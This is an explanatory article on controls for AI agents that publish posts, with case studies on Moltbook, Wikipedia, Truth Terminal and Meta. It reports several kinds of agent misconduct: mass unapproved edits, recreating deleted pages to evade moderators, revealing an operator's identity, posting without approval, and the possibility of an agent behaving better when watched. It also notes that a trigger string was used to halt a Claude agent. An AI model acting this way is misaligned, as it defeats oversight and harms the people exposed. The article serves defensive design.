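# Outbound guardrails for AI agents that publish: rate limits, human review, category blocks and personal-data filters

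## How an agent's post reaches the public, and where it can be stopped

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as produce text. Some agents have tools for posting to a forum, editing a wiki or sending email. The operator is the person or organisation that sets up and runs the agent. A publishing agent is one that can put content before people outside its operator's control, by public post or unsolicited message. The platform is the site or service that receives and shows the agent's posts.

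An outbound guardrail is any control on what leaves the agent. Operators and platforms can use four main kinds: limits on how often the agent may post, human review of its posts, blocks on risky categories of content, and filters for personal data. They act at different points between the model and the reader.

### The path of one post

OpenClaw, an open-source program released in November 2025, turns a language model into a personal assistant that reads files, keeps notes between sessions and acts through other services. Moltbook is a Reddit-style forum built for OpenClaw agents. Wilson, Dang and colleagues ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week to study how an agent's configuration shapes its behaviour (*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, 2026). The personality file had the widest effect. The paper's appendices also give an unusually full record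 of how an agent produces a post.

Each post started with a cron job, a command that a server runs on a schedule. Every 20 minutes, the job sent the agent a one-line prompt such as "Check your Moltbook heartbeat and engage with the platform." OpenClaw also loaded the agent's workspace, a folder of plain text files. SOUL.md described a personality, AGENTS.md held operating rules, MEMORY.md held notes from earlier sessions, and HEARTBEAT.md held the checklist for these scheduled runs.

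The checklist had seven steps. The agent fetched its notifications and answered comments on its own posts, then fetched the 25 newest posts on the forum, picked three and commented. The remaining steps covered upvoting, following, writing a new post "if inspired", and recording when the check took place. To publish anything, the agent had to make a tool call, in which the model produces a structured request and the software around it carries the request out. Here the call was an ordinary web request to Moltbook's API, the interface through which programs use the site.

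Moltbook held the comment until the agent solved an arithmetic problem unrelated to the comment's content. The problem was written in words with stray symbols scattered through the text, and the agent had five minutes to return the answer to two decimal places. A wrong or late answer left the comment pending, and ten failures brought a suspension.

No step required a person, though the researchers sometimes restarted stalled sessions by hand. Each agent ran about 400 sessions in the week. At three comments a session, an agent on a 20-minute timer would post 216 comments a day if nothing else limited it.

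OpenClaw has since replaced HEARTBEAT.md with scheduled automation jobs. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, the job that comes with a new installation runs every 30 minutes by default and reports to the owner by private message. An operator who wants the agent to post on a forum has to write that into a job.

### What can go wrong

The most obvious harm is flooding, where agents post so much that they bury other people's contributions and use up the moderators' time. Edits that would each be a nuisance become a serious problem in large numbers. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* that researchers had found more than 15,000 edits from OpenAI agents on DseWiki, a German programming wiki.

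Unwanted contact means emails or direct messages to people who never asked for them. Each message does little harm, perhaps taking a minute of a stranger's time and leaving some doubt about whether a person is behind it, but an agent on a timer can message a great many strangers.

A single post attacking a named person is enough to cause harm. Wilson and colleagues cite the case of Scott Shambaugh, a software maintainer who wrote in 2026 that an AI agent had published a "hit piece" on him. A single post can also cause harm by giving false or dangerous advice, such as the wrong dose of a medicine or the wrong legal deadline. In that case the person harmed is a reader who trusted the post, and the operator and the platform may never hear of it.

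The last harm is exposure of private material. An assistant that reads its operator's files and mail can reproduce what it finds there, including personal data (information about an identified or identifiable person, such as contact details) and credentials (passwords, access keys and similar secrets that let their holder into an account or system). Once a credential is public, others can find and use it. Fortune (2026) reported that the researcher Kenneth DeGraff found agents had searched the open web for exposed API keys and used them to pull data from a US crime-statistics site run by the FBI. One key came from a code-sharing page on GitHub, whose obscurity had not protected it. The damage was slight because the statistics were already public.

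### Why a post is hard to take back

Stopping a bad post before publication matters because deleting it later removes only the platform's own copy. By then a search engine may have indexed the page, a web archive may have saved it, and readers may have quoted it or taken screenshots. The sender of an email loses control of it once it reaches someone else's server.

Copying can be even faster on a forum for agents, because programs read the site on a schedule. Moltbook's API supplies posts and comments in bulk, and Wilson and colleagues collected their whole dataset that way. An agent that reads a post can also save its contents to a memory file, which remains even if the post is later deleted from Moltbook.

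Agents can also work around removal. When a DseWiki moderator began deleting pages in June 2026, agents reportedly created backup pages to continue their activity (Outlook Business, *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May*).

A leaked credential is the only case with a good remedy, because the owner can cancel the key and make every copy useless. A person's home address or reputation can't be replaced that way. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, advises operators to replace keys regularly, and immediately when an agent behaves oddly.

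### Where a control can sit

The path offers five places to intervene.

| Point on the path | Who controls it | What a control there can do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | Operator | Steer what the model writes and tries to send |
| A gate before the posting tool | Operator | Block, rewrite or hold a post before it leaves |
| The network exit | Operator, or whoever runs the operator's network | Refuse, slow or inspect requests to outside sites |
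| The platform's intake | Platform | Cap, hold or reject posts from any agent |
| Removal afterwards | Platform, and the operator where the account allows deletion | Reduce how many more people see the post |

A gate is a check, run by software outside the model, that a post must pass before it is sent. A gate placed before the posting tool can check both the full text and which agent wrote it, but it misses posts sent by another route. The Moltbook agents posted by web request, so a gate attached only to a tool named "post" would have missed every comment they made.

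The network exit covers more routes. IMDA recommends sending all outbound traffic through a proxy, an intermediary server that controls which services the agent may contact, enforces rate limits and inspects requests. The proxy can also hold the credentials. The agent sends a placeholder and the proxy swaps in the real key, so a request that bypasses the proxy arrives without the real key. Restricting an agent to read-only web access is not a complete barrier, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*.

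A platform cannot see an operator's controls and has no reason to rely on them, but its own controls apply to everyone who posts there. When the agents in the Moltbook experiment reached the site's posting limits, their timers kept firing but no posts appeared. Operators also depend on the platform's security. A breach at Moltbook in February 2026 reportedly exposed about 1.5 million API keys, and anyone who holds an agent's key can post under its name without going through its operator's controls.

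### Instructions and gates

An instruction is a rule in the agent's prompt or files, and the model may fail to follow it. For example, the default AGENTS.md that Wilson and colleagues print lists emails, tweets and public posts under "Ask first". Agents with this rule also received, every 20 minutes, a prompt to engage with Moltbook and a checklist to complete in full, and they posted. This wasn't simply disobedience, since the operators plainly wanted posts. But the instructions conflicted, and only the model's output determined which one the agents followed.

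The current default in OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template* is looser because "Ask first" covers only public or outbound actions that the user did not request. That removes the contradiction, but the model has to decide what counts as a request.

A gate prevents the posting tool from running until a check has passed, regardless of how the model interprets its instructions. OpenClaw's *Tool call policy hooks* describes code that the operator installs to run before each tool call. This code can block the call, rewrite its contents or pause the agent until a person approves. A request for approval freezes the contents, so the call can post only the text the person approved. In *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into gates, each approval covers one attempt, and a retry after a failure needs a new one. A blocked call returns an error that identifies the rule, so the agent can revise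 its plan.

*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) uses the term "Pretty Please" policy for rules that exist only in the prompt when software could enforce them. One of its sample prompts includes the rule "never share personal data". The paper acknowledges that some rules are too fuzzy for exact code and need a probabilistic judge, in practice often another model.

A gate can lose much of its advantage over prompt instructions when a model does the judging. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) found that, without a policy in its prompt, the agent under test made forbidden tool calls in over 98% of the episodes designed to provoke them. With the policy in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 5 had violation rates of about 15% and 13% on the paper's two test sets. Three off-the-shelf models acting as external guards were hardly better, letting through between 10% and 17%, while a guard trained for the job let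 through about 8%. The setups differed somewhat, since the guards judged fixed proposals while the agent could revise its own, but instructions clearly prevent many violations, and adding a second model as a guard doesn't guarantee a better result.

The firm guarantees come from rules that software can check exactly, such as a count of posts or a recorded approval. However, *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out that a wrong rule or a missing exception still produces a wrong decision. The agent must also be unable to change the gate. OpenClaw can edit files and run commands, so IMDA wants outbound network controls, logging and the kill switch on a separate layer that the agent cannot modify.

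### The four controls

A rate limit caps the number of posts or messages in a given time. Because it ignores content, software can enforce it exactly, at the operator's gate, the network exit or the platform's intake. It works directly against flooding and mass emailing. It does not stop a single defamatory post, but it limits how many more follow before someone notices.

Human review requires a person to approve a post before it is published. Early-post review covers an agent's first posts and relaxes once they prove acceptable, while standing approval covers every post indefinitely. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes software that scans the code an agent has generated, pauses when it finds a sensitive tool call, and resumes on approval. An operator can also make that approval automatic, which removes the human review. IMDA suggests letting agents handle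 low-risk work alone while people approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as external communications on behalf of an organisation. A reviewer can in principle catch any of the harms above, but few people would read 216 comments a day carefully.

A category block stops posts of a given kind, such as medical or legal advice. It is the least precise of the controls, because something has to judge what a post is about. For example, "Drink more water in hot weather" is arguably medical advice. Operators can write the block as an instruction to the agent, enforce it with a classifier at a gate, or do both.

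A personal-data filter is software that finds personal data in an outgoing post and either masks the data or blocks the post. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC08-BP02 Output filtering for sensitive information* recommends masking for most kinds of data and blocking for credentials. It warns against relying on the model to censor itself and against masking so broadly that users start to work around the filter.

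### When the check itself fails

When a gate crashes, times out or loses its connection, it either blocks the post (fails closed) or lets it through (fails open). Operators should check how each gate fails, because a single product can contain both kinds. According to OpenClaw's *Hook reference*, a check that runs before a tool call fails closed. If it crashes or exceeds its time limit, 15 seconds by default, the call does not happen. A check on outgoing messages fails open. OpenClaw logs the error and delivers the message anyway, so a personal-data filter installed there could let personal data through if it broke. OpenClaw advises using a gate that fails closed for any policy requirement. It treats unanswered approval requests as refusals.

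Other products tend to fail open. In May 2026 Anthropic documented that, for most checks in its coding agent Claude Code, a script stopped an action only if it ended with exit code 2. Exit code 1, the usual Unix signal for failure, did not stop the action, and neither did an HTTP check that timed out. Anthropic has since added a setting with the values "continue" and "block", and "continue" remains the default for HTTP checks. The guardrail product described in Cisco's *Fail modes* likewise lets an action through with a warning when its checking service is unreachable, unless the operator chooses a stricter setting.

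Letting actions through when a check fails has some merit for a coding assistant, because a broken check would otherwise halt all work, and a programmer can undo most of what slips past. A publishing gate should instead block posts when its own check fails, since an hour's delay usually does little harm, while a wrongly released post may be impossible to recall. Urgent notices, such as a warning about a service outage, are an exception, and the better fallback for them is a person who can approve posts by hand. A gate that blocks on failure also needs an alarm, or the operator may not realize the checker is broken and assume the agent has nothing to post. IMDA advises testing controls by deliberately attempting forbidden actions. For a publishing gate, one of those tests should be to switch the checker off and try to post.

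## Trial periods for automated editors on Wikipedia

Bots, which are programs that edit automatically, have worked on Wikipedia since 2002, and volunteers were reviewing their first edits well before language models could write an article. A bot usually does one repetitive job, such as archiving old discussions. On the English edition, its operator must get approval for that job, normally after a short trial during which people watch the edits. This process is early-post review run by a platform, and it shows what a clean trial can establish and where a trial stops being useful for a publishing agent.

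### From request to approval

As of May 2024, Wikipedia's bot policy leaves the decision on each bot to the Bot Approvals Group, volunteers with experience of writing and running bots. The operator should be an editor in good standing who knows the kind of work proposed. The operator gives the bot its own account, usually with "Bot" at the end of the name, and files a public request. In it, the operator must state precisely what the bot will do and should link to discussions in which other editors agreed they want the job done. The operator must also disclose whether the bot runs unattended, how often it runs and at what rate.

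A member of the group then typically approves a trial and sets its length in edits or days. The operator reviews the trial edits and repairs any mistakes, and other editors can comment on the results. If problems appear, the group can extend the trial until the community is confident in the bot. The group can also skip the trial for a simple, uncontroversial task or reject a controversial task immediately.

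In February 2024, an editor invited two people who worked on copyright problems to comment on the approval request for CopyPatrolBot (*Bots/Requests for approval/CopyPatrolBot*, 2024). Primefac, a member of the approvals group, set a 30-day trial and asked for a progress report at the end. Some requests take far longer. Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval* list from the same month shows CapsuleBot 2 on an extended trial eight months after its operator filed the request, and DoggoBot 10 still in trial after almost a year.

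Approval covers the stated task and small adjustments to it. For example, the operator of a bot that archives one project's discussions may change the age at which it archives threads, but should probably request approval again before having it archive another project's page. An approved account also receives a "bot" flag, which by default hides its edits from the list of recent changes. The bot's edits therefore get less scrutiny after the trial, when it starts working at full speed.

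### Speed limits and the power to stop a bot

By convention, a bot makes no more than 20 edits a minute without explicit permission. It should run slowly enough for people to review its edits during a trial, and afterwards for all but the most urgent tasks. Operators can also have their bots slow down when Wikipedia's database servers fall behind.

At the conventional limit of twenty edits a minute, an approved bot could make 28,800 edits a day. It would need about twelve and a half hours to match the roughly 15,000 edits that OpenAI agents made on DseWiki. The cap mostly protects the servers and gives reviewers a chance to keep up, while the requirement to approve each task keeps out unwanted edits.

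Many bots have a stop button on their user page. If a bot is causing significant trouble, editors should try the button first and then talk to the operator. If there is no button, or the matter is urgent, they can ask for a block at the administrators' noticeboard. Wikipedia's software enforces a block, but the stop button works only if the operator has programmed the bot to respond to it. Any administrator may block a bot that is unapproved or does something its approval doesn't cover, and the approvals group can withdraw its approval.

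### What 50 clean edits prove

Suppose a bot makes 50 trial edits and reviewers find no error. If the bot's true error rate is p, and each edit goes wrong independently of the others, the chance of 50 clean edits is (1 − p)^50. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058, or 5.8%

A bot with an error rate above about 5.8% would complete a 50-edit trial without an error less than one time in twenty. The true rate of a bot that does so may be far lower, possibly zero, but 50 edits are too few to show it. A single error among the 50 would raise the upper bound from 5.8% to about 9.1%.

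For larger trials, dividing 3 by the number of clean edits gives nearly the same answer, so bounding the error rate at 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean edits. If a trial's length is set in days, it first has to be converted to a number of edits. A bot that made five edits a day for 30 days would have made 150 edits, and if all of them were clean, the upper bound would be about 2%.

At 20 edits a minute, an error rate of 5.8% means about 70 bad edits an hour, while 0.1% means roughly one. For an agent posting 216 comments a day, like the hypothetical Moltbook agent in the previous section, the same rates mean about 13 bad comments a day or one every five days. To reach the 0.1% bound, the agent would need two weeks to write 3,000 comments, and a person who spent a minute on each would need 50 hours to read them.

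The acceptable error rate depends on the harm an error causes. Wikipedia lets some anti-vandalism bots run unsupervised with a false positive rate that the community has accepted, and an editor can restore a good edit that a bot removes by mistake. Publishing someone's home address can't be undone, so even one such post in a thousand may be too many.

Repeated attempts weaken the evidence further. A bot that gets 5% of its edits wrong has about an 8% chance of making no errors in a 50-edit trial. Over ten trials, it has about a 55% chance of at least one clean result. A platform that lets an operator start again under a new account should count the failed trials as well as the clean one.

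### Faults that appear in the first few posts

These figures understate the value of early review, because many faults are systematic. A broken template or a misread instruction affects all or a large share of posts, so a reviewer sees it almost at once. The table gives the chance that a fault appears at least once during a trial, again assuming that edits are independent.

| How often the fault occurs | In 10 edits | In 50 edits | In 3,000 edits |
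|---|---|---|---|
| Every edit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 edit in 10 | 65% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 edit in 100 | 10% | 39% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 edit in 1,000 | 1% | 5% | 95% |

A reviewer who reads fifty trial edits will almost certainly find a fault that affects one edit in ten, but will probably miss one that affects one in a hundred. The first ten edits are enough to reveal any fault that affects every edit. Most of the benefit therefore comes from reading a few edits at the start, before the agent has repeated its mistake hundreds of times.

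Reviewing an agent's early posts therefore works well for checking whether its operator has set it up properly, but it can't reliably rule out a rare, serious post. That requires either a filter for the specific harm or a person who approves every post, which the next section covers.

### When a clean trial stops being evidence

The 5.8% bound is valid only if errors are independent, reviewers recognise every error, and the bot does the same job in the same way after the trial. Any of these conditions can fail, and all three are less likely to hold for language-model agents.

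Errors in an agent's edits tend to cluster. If an agent misunderstands a source, it may repeat the mistake throughout an article. In the extreme case, where all the edits to an article are right or wrong together, 50 edits spread across five articles provide only five independent observations, and the upper bound on the error rate is about 45%.

Reviewers also miss errors, especially when false statements are as fluent as true ones. Wikipedia's information page on large language models warns that someone who spot-checks some of the text and finds no problems is biased towards accepting the rest. If reviewers notice only half of the errors, the upper bound on the error rate after 50 apparently clean edits doubles to 11.6%.

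A trial assumes that the bot will stay the same. A new model version breaks that assumption even if the operator keeps the same account name and instructions, so the count of trial edits should start again. Less visible changes also matter, such as when an OpenClaw agent reads notes from its earlier sessions and the model's input changes from week to week without any decision by the operator.

An agent's 50 clean edits about astronomy are little evidence of how it would handle the biography of a living person, where a mistake can be defamatory. Wikipedia deals with this by requiring a new approval request for a completely new task. An operator could similarly return an agent to full review whenever it starts posting on a new subject or site.

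The most difficult case for a trial is an agent that behaves differently when it knows it is being observed. The agent might read the page that announces its trial, or find a note in its own files saying that a person is checking its posts. The trial would then measure only its behaviour under review, and 3,000 clean edits would be no better evidence than 50 of how it will behave afterwards.

Checking random posts after the trial, without telling the agent which ones, reduces the problem. Suppose a person reads one in twenty of those 216 daily comments, or about 11 a day. If a change makes a tenth of the comments bad, that person has about a 97% chance of seeing a bad one within three days. By then the agent will have posted about 65 bad comments. Random checks limit how long a new fault can last, but they can't stop a single post from doing irreversible harm because they happen after it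 is published.

### Fixed tasks and open tasks

The approvals group rarely has to rely on statistics alone, because it can refuse tasks that are hard to check. The policy says that unsupervised bots should not make "context-sensitive changes", which include even spelling corrections. One exception is for operators who can show that there will be no false positives, for example by listing every change before the bot runs. Reviewers can then check every planned edit instead of a sample.

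Operators of a classic bot may also publish its code, which lets another programmer work out what the bot would do in situations that never came up in the trial.

Neither method works well for an agent with an open-ended task. Nobody can list its edits in advance, because they depend on what it reads and what the model generates. Its code shows which actions it can take, but not what text it will write.

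Libera.Chat, a volunteer-run chat network, judges agents by what they are able to do. Its staff assume that a language model is "capable of spuriously taking any action its harness allows", according to a rule quoted in Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026). The harness is the software that connects the model to its tools, so removing a dangerous tool helps an agent's case in a way that a good record does not. Bots also need permission from a channel's operators before they join. People still kept deploying agents built on OpenClaw and a similar program, Hermes, and several sent emails suggesting they thought the policy did not apply to their software.

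An operator can make a trial more informative by making the agent's task more like a bot's. For example, an agent whose tools only allow it to replace dead links can make a narrow range of mistakes, and 50 reviewed edits would cover much of it.

### The TomWikiAssist dispute

In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing English Wikipedia. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia's AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026), citing the news site 404 Media, reports that the operator had told the agent behind the account to contribute to articles it found interesting. The agent's blog, quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, listed "Long Bets", "Constitutional AI" and "Scalable Oversight" among the new articles. No person approved the agent's changes before they went live, and in another blog post, quoted by Gizmodo,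 the agent conceded that it had not filed for approval.

The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* gives the most detailed chronology. Volunteers who check new articles recognised "Long Bets" as AI-generated and flagged it on March 6. The agent then disclosed that it was built with Anthropic's model Claude and ran on OpenClaw. An editor posted a string of characters designed to trigger Claude's safety features, and the agent stopped responding. Another editor blocked the agent's account.

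Blocked users can usually still write on their own talk page. Several days later, the editor who had blocked the account asked there what the agent had been for, in case it was still running. The agent posted a long answer that included the full name of its alleged operator, though Wikipedia has strict rules against revealing people's identities. An editor then retried the string that had worked earlier, but it failed. The code history on GitHub indicated that the operator had changed the agent's software between the two attempts, so the earlier success was no longer evidence that the string would work.

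The agent next posted a complaint accusing the editor of incivility and harassment. After it also lost access to its talk page, it published its version of events on a blog and on Moltbook. That version was unreliable, since the blog described weeks of editing before anyone objected, while The Wikipedian's dates allow only a few days.

The articles did little damage. The loss of volunteers' time and the publication of a person's name, possibly the wrong one, did more harm. Wikipedia had an approval process, but its software did not prevent an unapproved agent from editing through an ordinary account. The volunteers' review of new articles was the check that worked, and it happened after publication.

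Had the operator filed a request, it would almost certainly have failed before any trial, because "articles it found interesting" is not a precise task and Wikipedia already had a guideline against generating new articles with language models. The agent named its operator and accused an editor during an argument, and a trial of fifty clean articles would have given reviewers very little evidence of what it would post in one.

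Classic bots rarely get into that position, because under the bot policy operators should not use a bot's account to answer messages about the bot. An agent's operator could enforce the same rule with a gate that blocks the agent from posting to talk pages and passes messages about it to a person. Such a gate would probably have prevented the disclosure and the complaint on Wikipedia, though the agent could still have written about the dispute elsewhere.

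### Wikipedia's rules on AI-written text

Wikipedia's volunteers tightened their rules on AI-written text during this period. In August 2025 they made it easier to delete suspected AI-generated articles quickly. Under a guideline dated November 24, language models "should not be used to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The guideline did not cover additions to existing articles.

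On March 20, 2026, two weeks after volunteers flagged TomWikiAssist, editors accepted a broader ban on AI-generated content. The vote was 40 to 2, according to Information Age. Editors had been overwhelmed by reports of problems with AI text, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who proposed the ban, described it as a response to growing problems with both people and AI agents, Adair (2026) reported in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*.

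Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using them to generate or rewrite article content. Editors may still ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing and adopt some of them after human review, provided the model adds no content of its own. Translation from other language editions has separate rules.

The ban works like a category block, with the category defined by how someone produced the text. It also saves reviewers a great deal of work because, according to the information page, an editor who is reasonably certain that a model wrote a passage can act without identifying a specific error. Whoever added the passage has to show that it meets the site's standards. An agent that writes articles can therefore no longer gain acceptance through a long run of accurate edits.

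That makes identifying AI text the difficult part. Under the guideline, sanctions require more evidence than writing style, because some people naturally write like a language model. The information page also rules out experiments on the encyclopedia run solely to develop a model, although it allows responsible experiments in an editor's own user pages.

### Agents that never apply

Trial periods apply only to operators who request them. After the TomWikiAssist affair, some editors argued that the existing rule on "bot-like editing" already covered agents. Others pointed out that limits on speed and volume will not reveal an agent that edits at a human pace. On March 19, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. The account had made AI-generated edits to a range of articles despite warnings, and it connected through residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come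 from ordinary homes. The Wikipedian reported that the account became inactive and was blocked.

On October 5, 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, published an investigation into a larger case, in which agents it believes OpenAI operated had edited its wikis without seeking approval (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). OpenAI did not respond to Greig's request for comment.

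Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes a statement from the Foundation that almost all the edits were tests in "sandbox" areas, which general readers do not normally see. English Wikipedia's policy allows a very small number of test edits in such areas without approval. A few edits changed the configuration of a citation tool, and the Foundation believes that these were potentially malicious attempts to make the tool fetch data from other sites. A reviewer looking only for bad prose or false claims could easily have missed their purpose.

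The agents also sent millions of automated requests to Wikimedia's public interfaces and hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which searches the Foundation's database of structured facts. The Foundation said this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of the query service in May. Reviewing edits would not have caught the traffic, because reading a page or running a query doesn't create an edit. This kind of traffic needs a limit on requests, separate from any limit on posts, at the network exit or on the platform's servers.

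## Human approval of every post

Standing approval, where a person checks every post, can catch rare but serious problems that a trial period misses. How well it works depends largely on what the reviewer looks for and how attentive they remain after dozens of posts. It also requires that the agent cannot post without the reviewer's approval.

### The Claude Opus 3 newsletter

Anthropic retired its model Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026. The company now interviews models about their preferences before retiring them, and Opus 3 expressed interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works" outside conversations with users. Anthropic suggested a blog, which became Claude's Corner, a newsletter that would carry a weekly essay for at least three months, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

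Anthropic said its staff would read each essay and post it by hand. They would not edit the essays and would have a "high bar" for vetoing content. The Verge's *Anthropic gives its retired Claude AI a Substack* pointed out that the company did not specify what would justify a veto.

Posting by hand makes human approval a strong safeguard. If the reviewer is ill or forgets, the essay is late, but it can't go out unread. The workload is also small, since there is only one essay a week and a review might take half an hour.

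The ban on editing is a weakness. If an essay contains one false sentence about a real person, Anthropic's reviewer must either publish it or hold back the whole essay, and the high bar for holding an essay back favours publishing. Anthropic wants readers to see the model's own writing, and it says that Opus 3 does not speak for the company. That disclaimer is reasonable for odd opinions, but it does not protect a person whose reputation or privacy an essay damages. An operator who copies this arrangement could stay permissive about opinions and style but write down a few firm grounds for refusal, such as personal data or an unsupported accusation against a named person.

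The reviewer also needs to know what the model read before writing. Anthropic planned to try different prompts, including some that supplied news or company updates. A model given news is more likely to make claims about real people, and company updates could contain information that a reviewer wouldn't recognise as confidential from the essay alone.

### Truth Terminal

An earlier experiment shows that a person can screen an account's posts and still miss the main harm. Truth Terminal is an AI account on X that Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, released in 2024. Helm wrote in The Information that it posted "shock humor, memes and existential musings". The investor Marc Andreessen liked the account and gave it $50,000 in bitcoin.

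At about that time, the model wrote all the posts and Ayrey reviewed them and chose which to release, according to BlockBeats' *A few sentences made top Silicon Valley investors shell out $50,000*. Ayrey later told Agnew in an interview, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, that he selected among "branches" (alternative continuations of the model's text), generated more text from the parts he liked, and worked his way towards "novelty".

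A reviewer who selects posts for novelty, rather than checking them for harm, can make an account more extreme than the model behind it. Suppose one draft in 50 is outrageous, and a reviewer always publishes the most outrageous of ten drafts. About 18% of the published posts will then be outrageous, compared with 2% if the reviewer picked at random. Ayrey may have selected much less strongly, but any reviewer who rewards shock or surprise pushes the account in the same direction.

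The screening apparently loosened as the account grew. Agnew described the account as having "limited autonomy" to post, although Ayrey still spoke of selecting branches in the same interview. It is unclear how many posts went out without his approval.

In October 2024, crypto traders responded to the account's posts by creating Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), a memecoin, which is a token whose price depends mostly on the popularity of a joke. Truth Terminal endorsed it, and about a week later GOAT had a total market value of almost $300 million, according to Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?*. The bot's wallet held more than $500,000 in cryptocurrency, and its GOAT tokens were later worth over a million dollars.

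Blockworks called the endorsement an "apparently independent choice", so Ayrey may not have approved it, and he showed surprise at the attention from crypto traders. But an ordinary reviewer could easily have approved the post, since it was a joke about a joke token. The risk came from the account's followers, who were ready to buy and stood to lose money if they bought near a peak, even if no post contained a false statement. A reviewer would have needed a rule against endorsing anything people could invest in, which is in effect a category block that a person applies.

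Ayrey was also a poor choice of reviewer for financial posts, because his project gained when the token rose. He told Agnew that the model was so funny and memorable that it had talked him into doing things for it. Someone who reads one agent's output for months may also lose their sense of how it looks to a stranger. A second person occasionally reading a few posts would help with both problems.

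### The forum post at Meta

In March 2026, a software engineer at Meta used an in-house agent, similar to OpenClaw, to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The Information reported, citing internal communications and an incident report, that the agent also posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. Only the engineer was supposed to see the answer, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026).

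The advice was wrong, and an employee followed it. For nearly two hours, employees could access sensitive company and user data without authorisation. Meta classified the incident as Sev 1, its second-highest severity level, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. A Meta spokesperson confirmed the incident and said "no user data was mishandled". The company had no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

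The forum was internal, so the answer never reached the public, but the same failure could happen on a public forum. The agent was able to post without approval, and it is unclear whether Meta's software should have asked for it or the engineer only expected it to.

If each post had required approval, the engineer would have seen a request to post publicly after asking only for a private analysis. Spotting the wrong audience takes no technical knowledge, but spotting bad advice does, and an engineer who needs help analysing a question may not know the right answer. If the engineer had found the reply useful and approved it, the data would still have been exposed. The employee who followed the advice could also have questioned it, but didn't catch the error.

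An approval screen should therefore show a post's text, where it will appear and who can read it. In this case, it would have been simpler to deny the agent permission to post on the forum, since it only needed to analyse questions there.

### How closely people read what they approve

The best evidence on reviewers' attention comes from programming. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has traditionally asked its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and warns of "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

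A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 99% of the requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. A test of attention has to include requests that the reviewer should refuse.

Anthropic studied how 1,053 paid professional testers responded to a dangerous permission request while working on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no real effect. The researchers gave the same commands to auto mode, a feature in which a classifier model approves or blocks actions in place of the user.

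The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Readers can work out the full breakdown from Anthropic's figures for the disagreements.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

In this experiment, requiring approval from both the classifier and a human reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, almost the same as the classifier alone.

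Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers had none of their own work at stake, so a programmer protecting a real project might do better. Reading a post also differs from reading a command. Most people can understand a post more easily, but a false sentence may look ordinary, while a command that deletes everything looks alarming to someone who knows the language. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how many bad posts a reviewer would catch.

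The decline over a session is more worrying when a person must approve every post. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been clicking faster from the start. Fatigue is still a plausible explanation, and an agent that posts all day would give its reviewer a similarly repetitive task.

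People seem to engage more with larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of that gap probably reflects taste, since users may reject a safe plan because they dislike it.

Approval habits also change with experience. New users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises above 40% after roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, reporting on an Anthropic study. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rise from 5% of turns to 9%, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026). Experienced users approve fewer actions in advance and more often intervene when something looks wrong. This suits code better than publishing,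 where people may read a post before the operator intervenes.

Many users eventually turn off approval prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. If a publishing gate offers a similar option, users may turn off approval as soon as they get busy. A safer design would require a second person's agreement before anyone can turn it off.

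Operators can also save human attention for actions that affect other people. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who uses auto mode for all his coding. When Claude Code reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he switches back to manual approval and checks each review himself. Under the same approach, a publishing agent would read, search and draft freely, and need a person's approval only to post.

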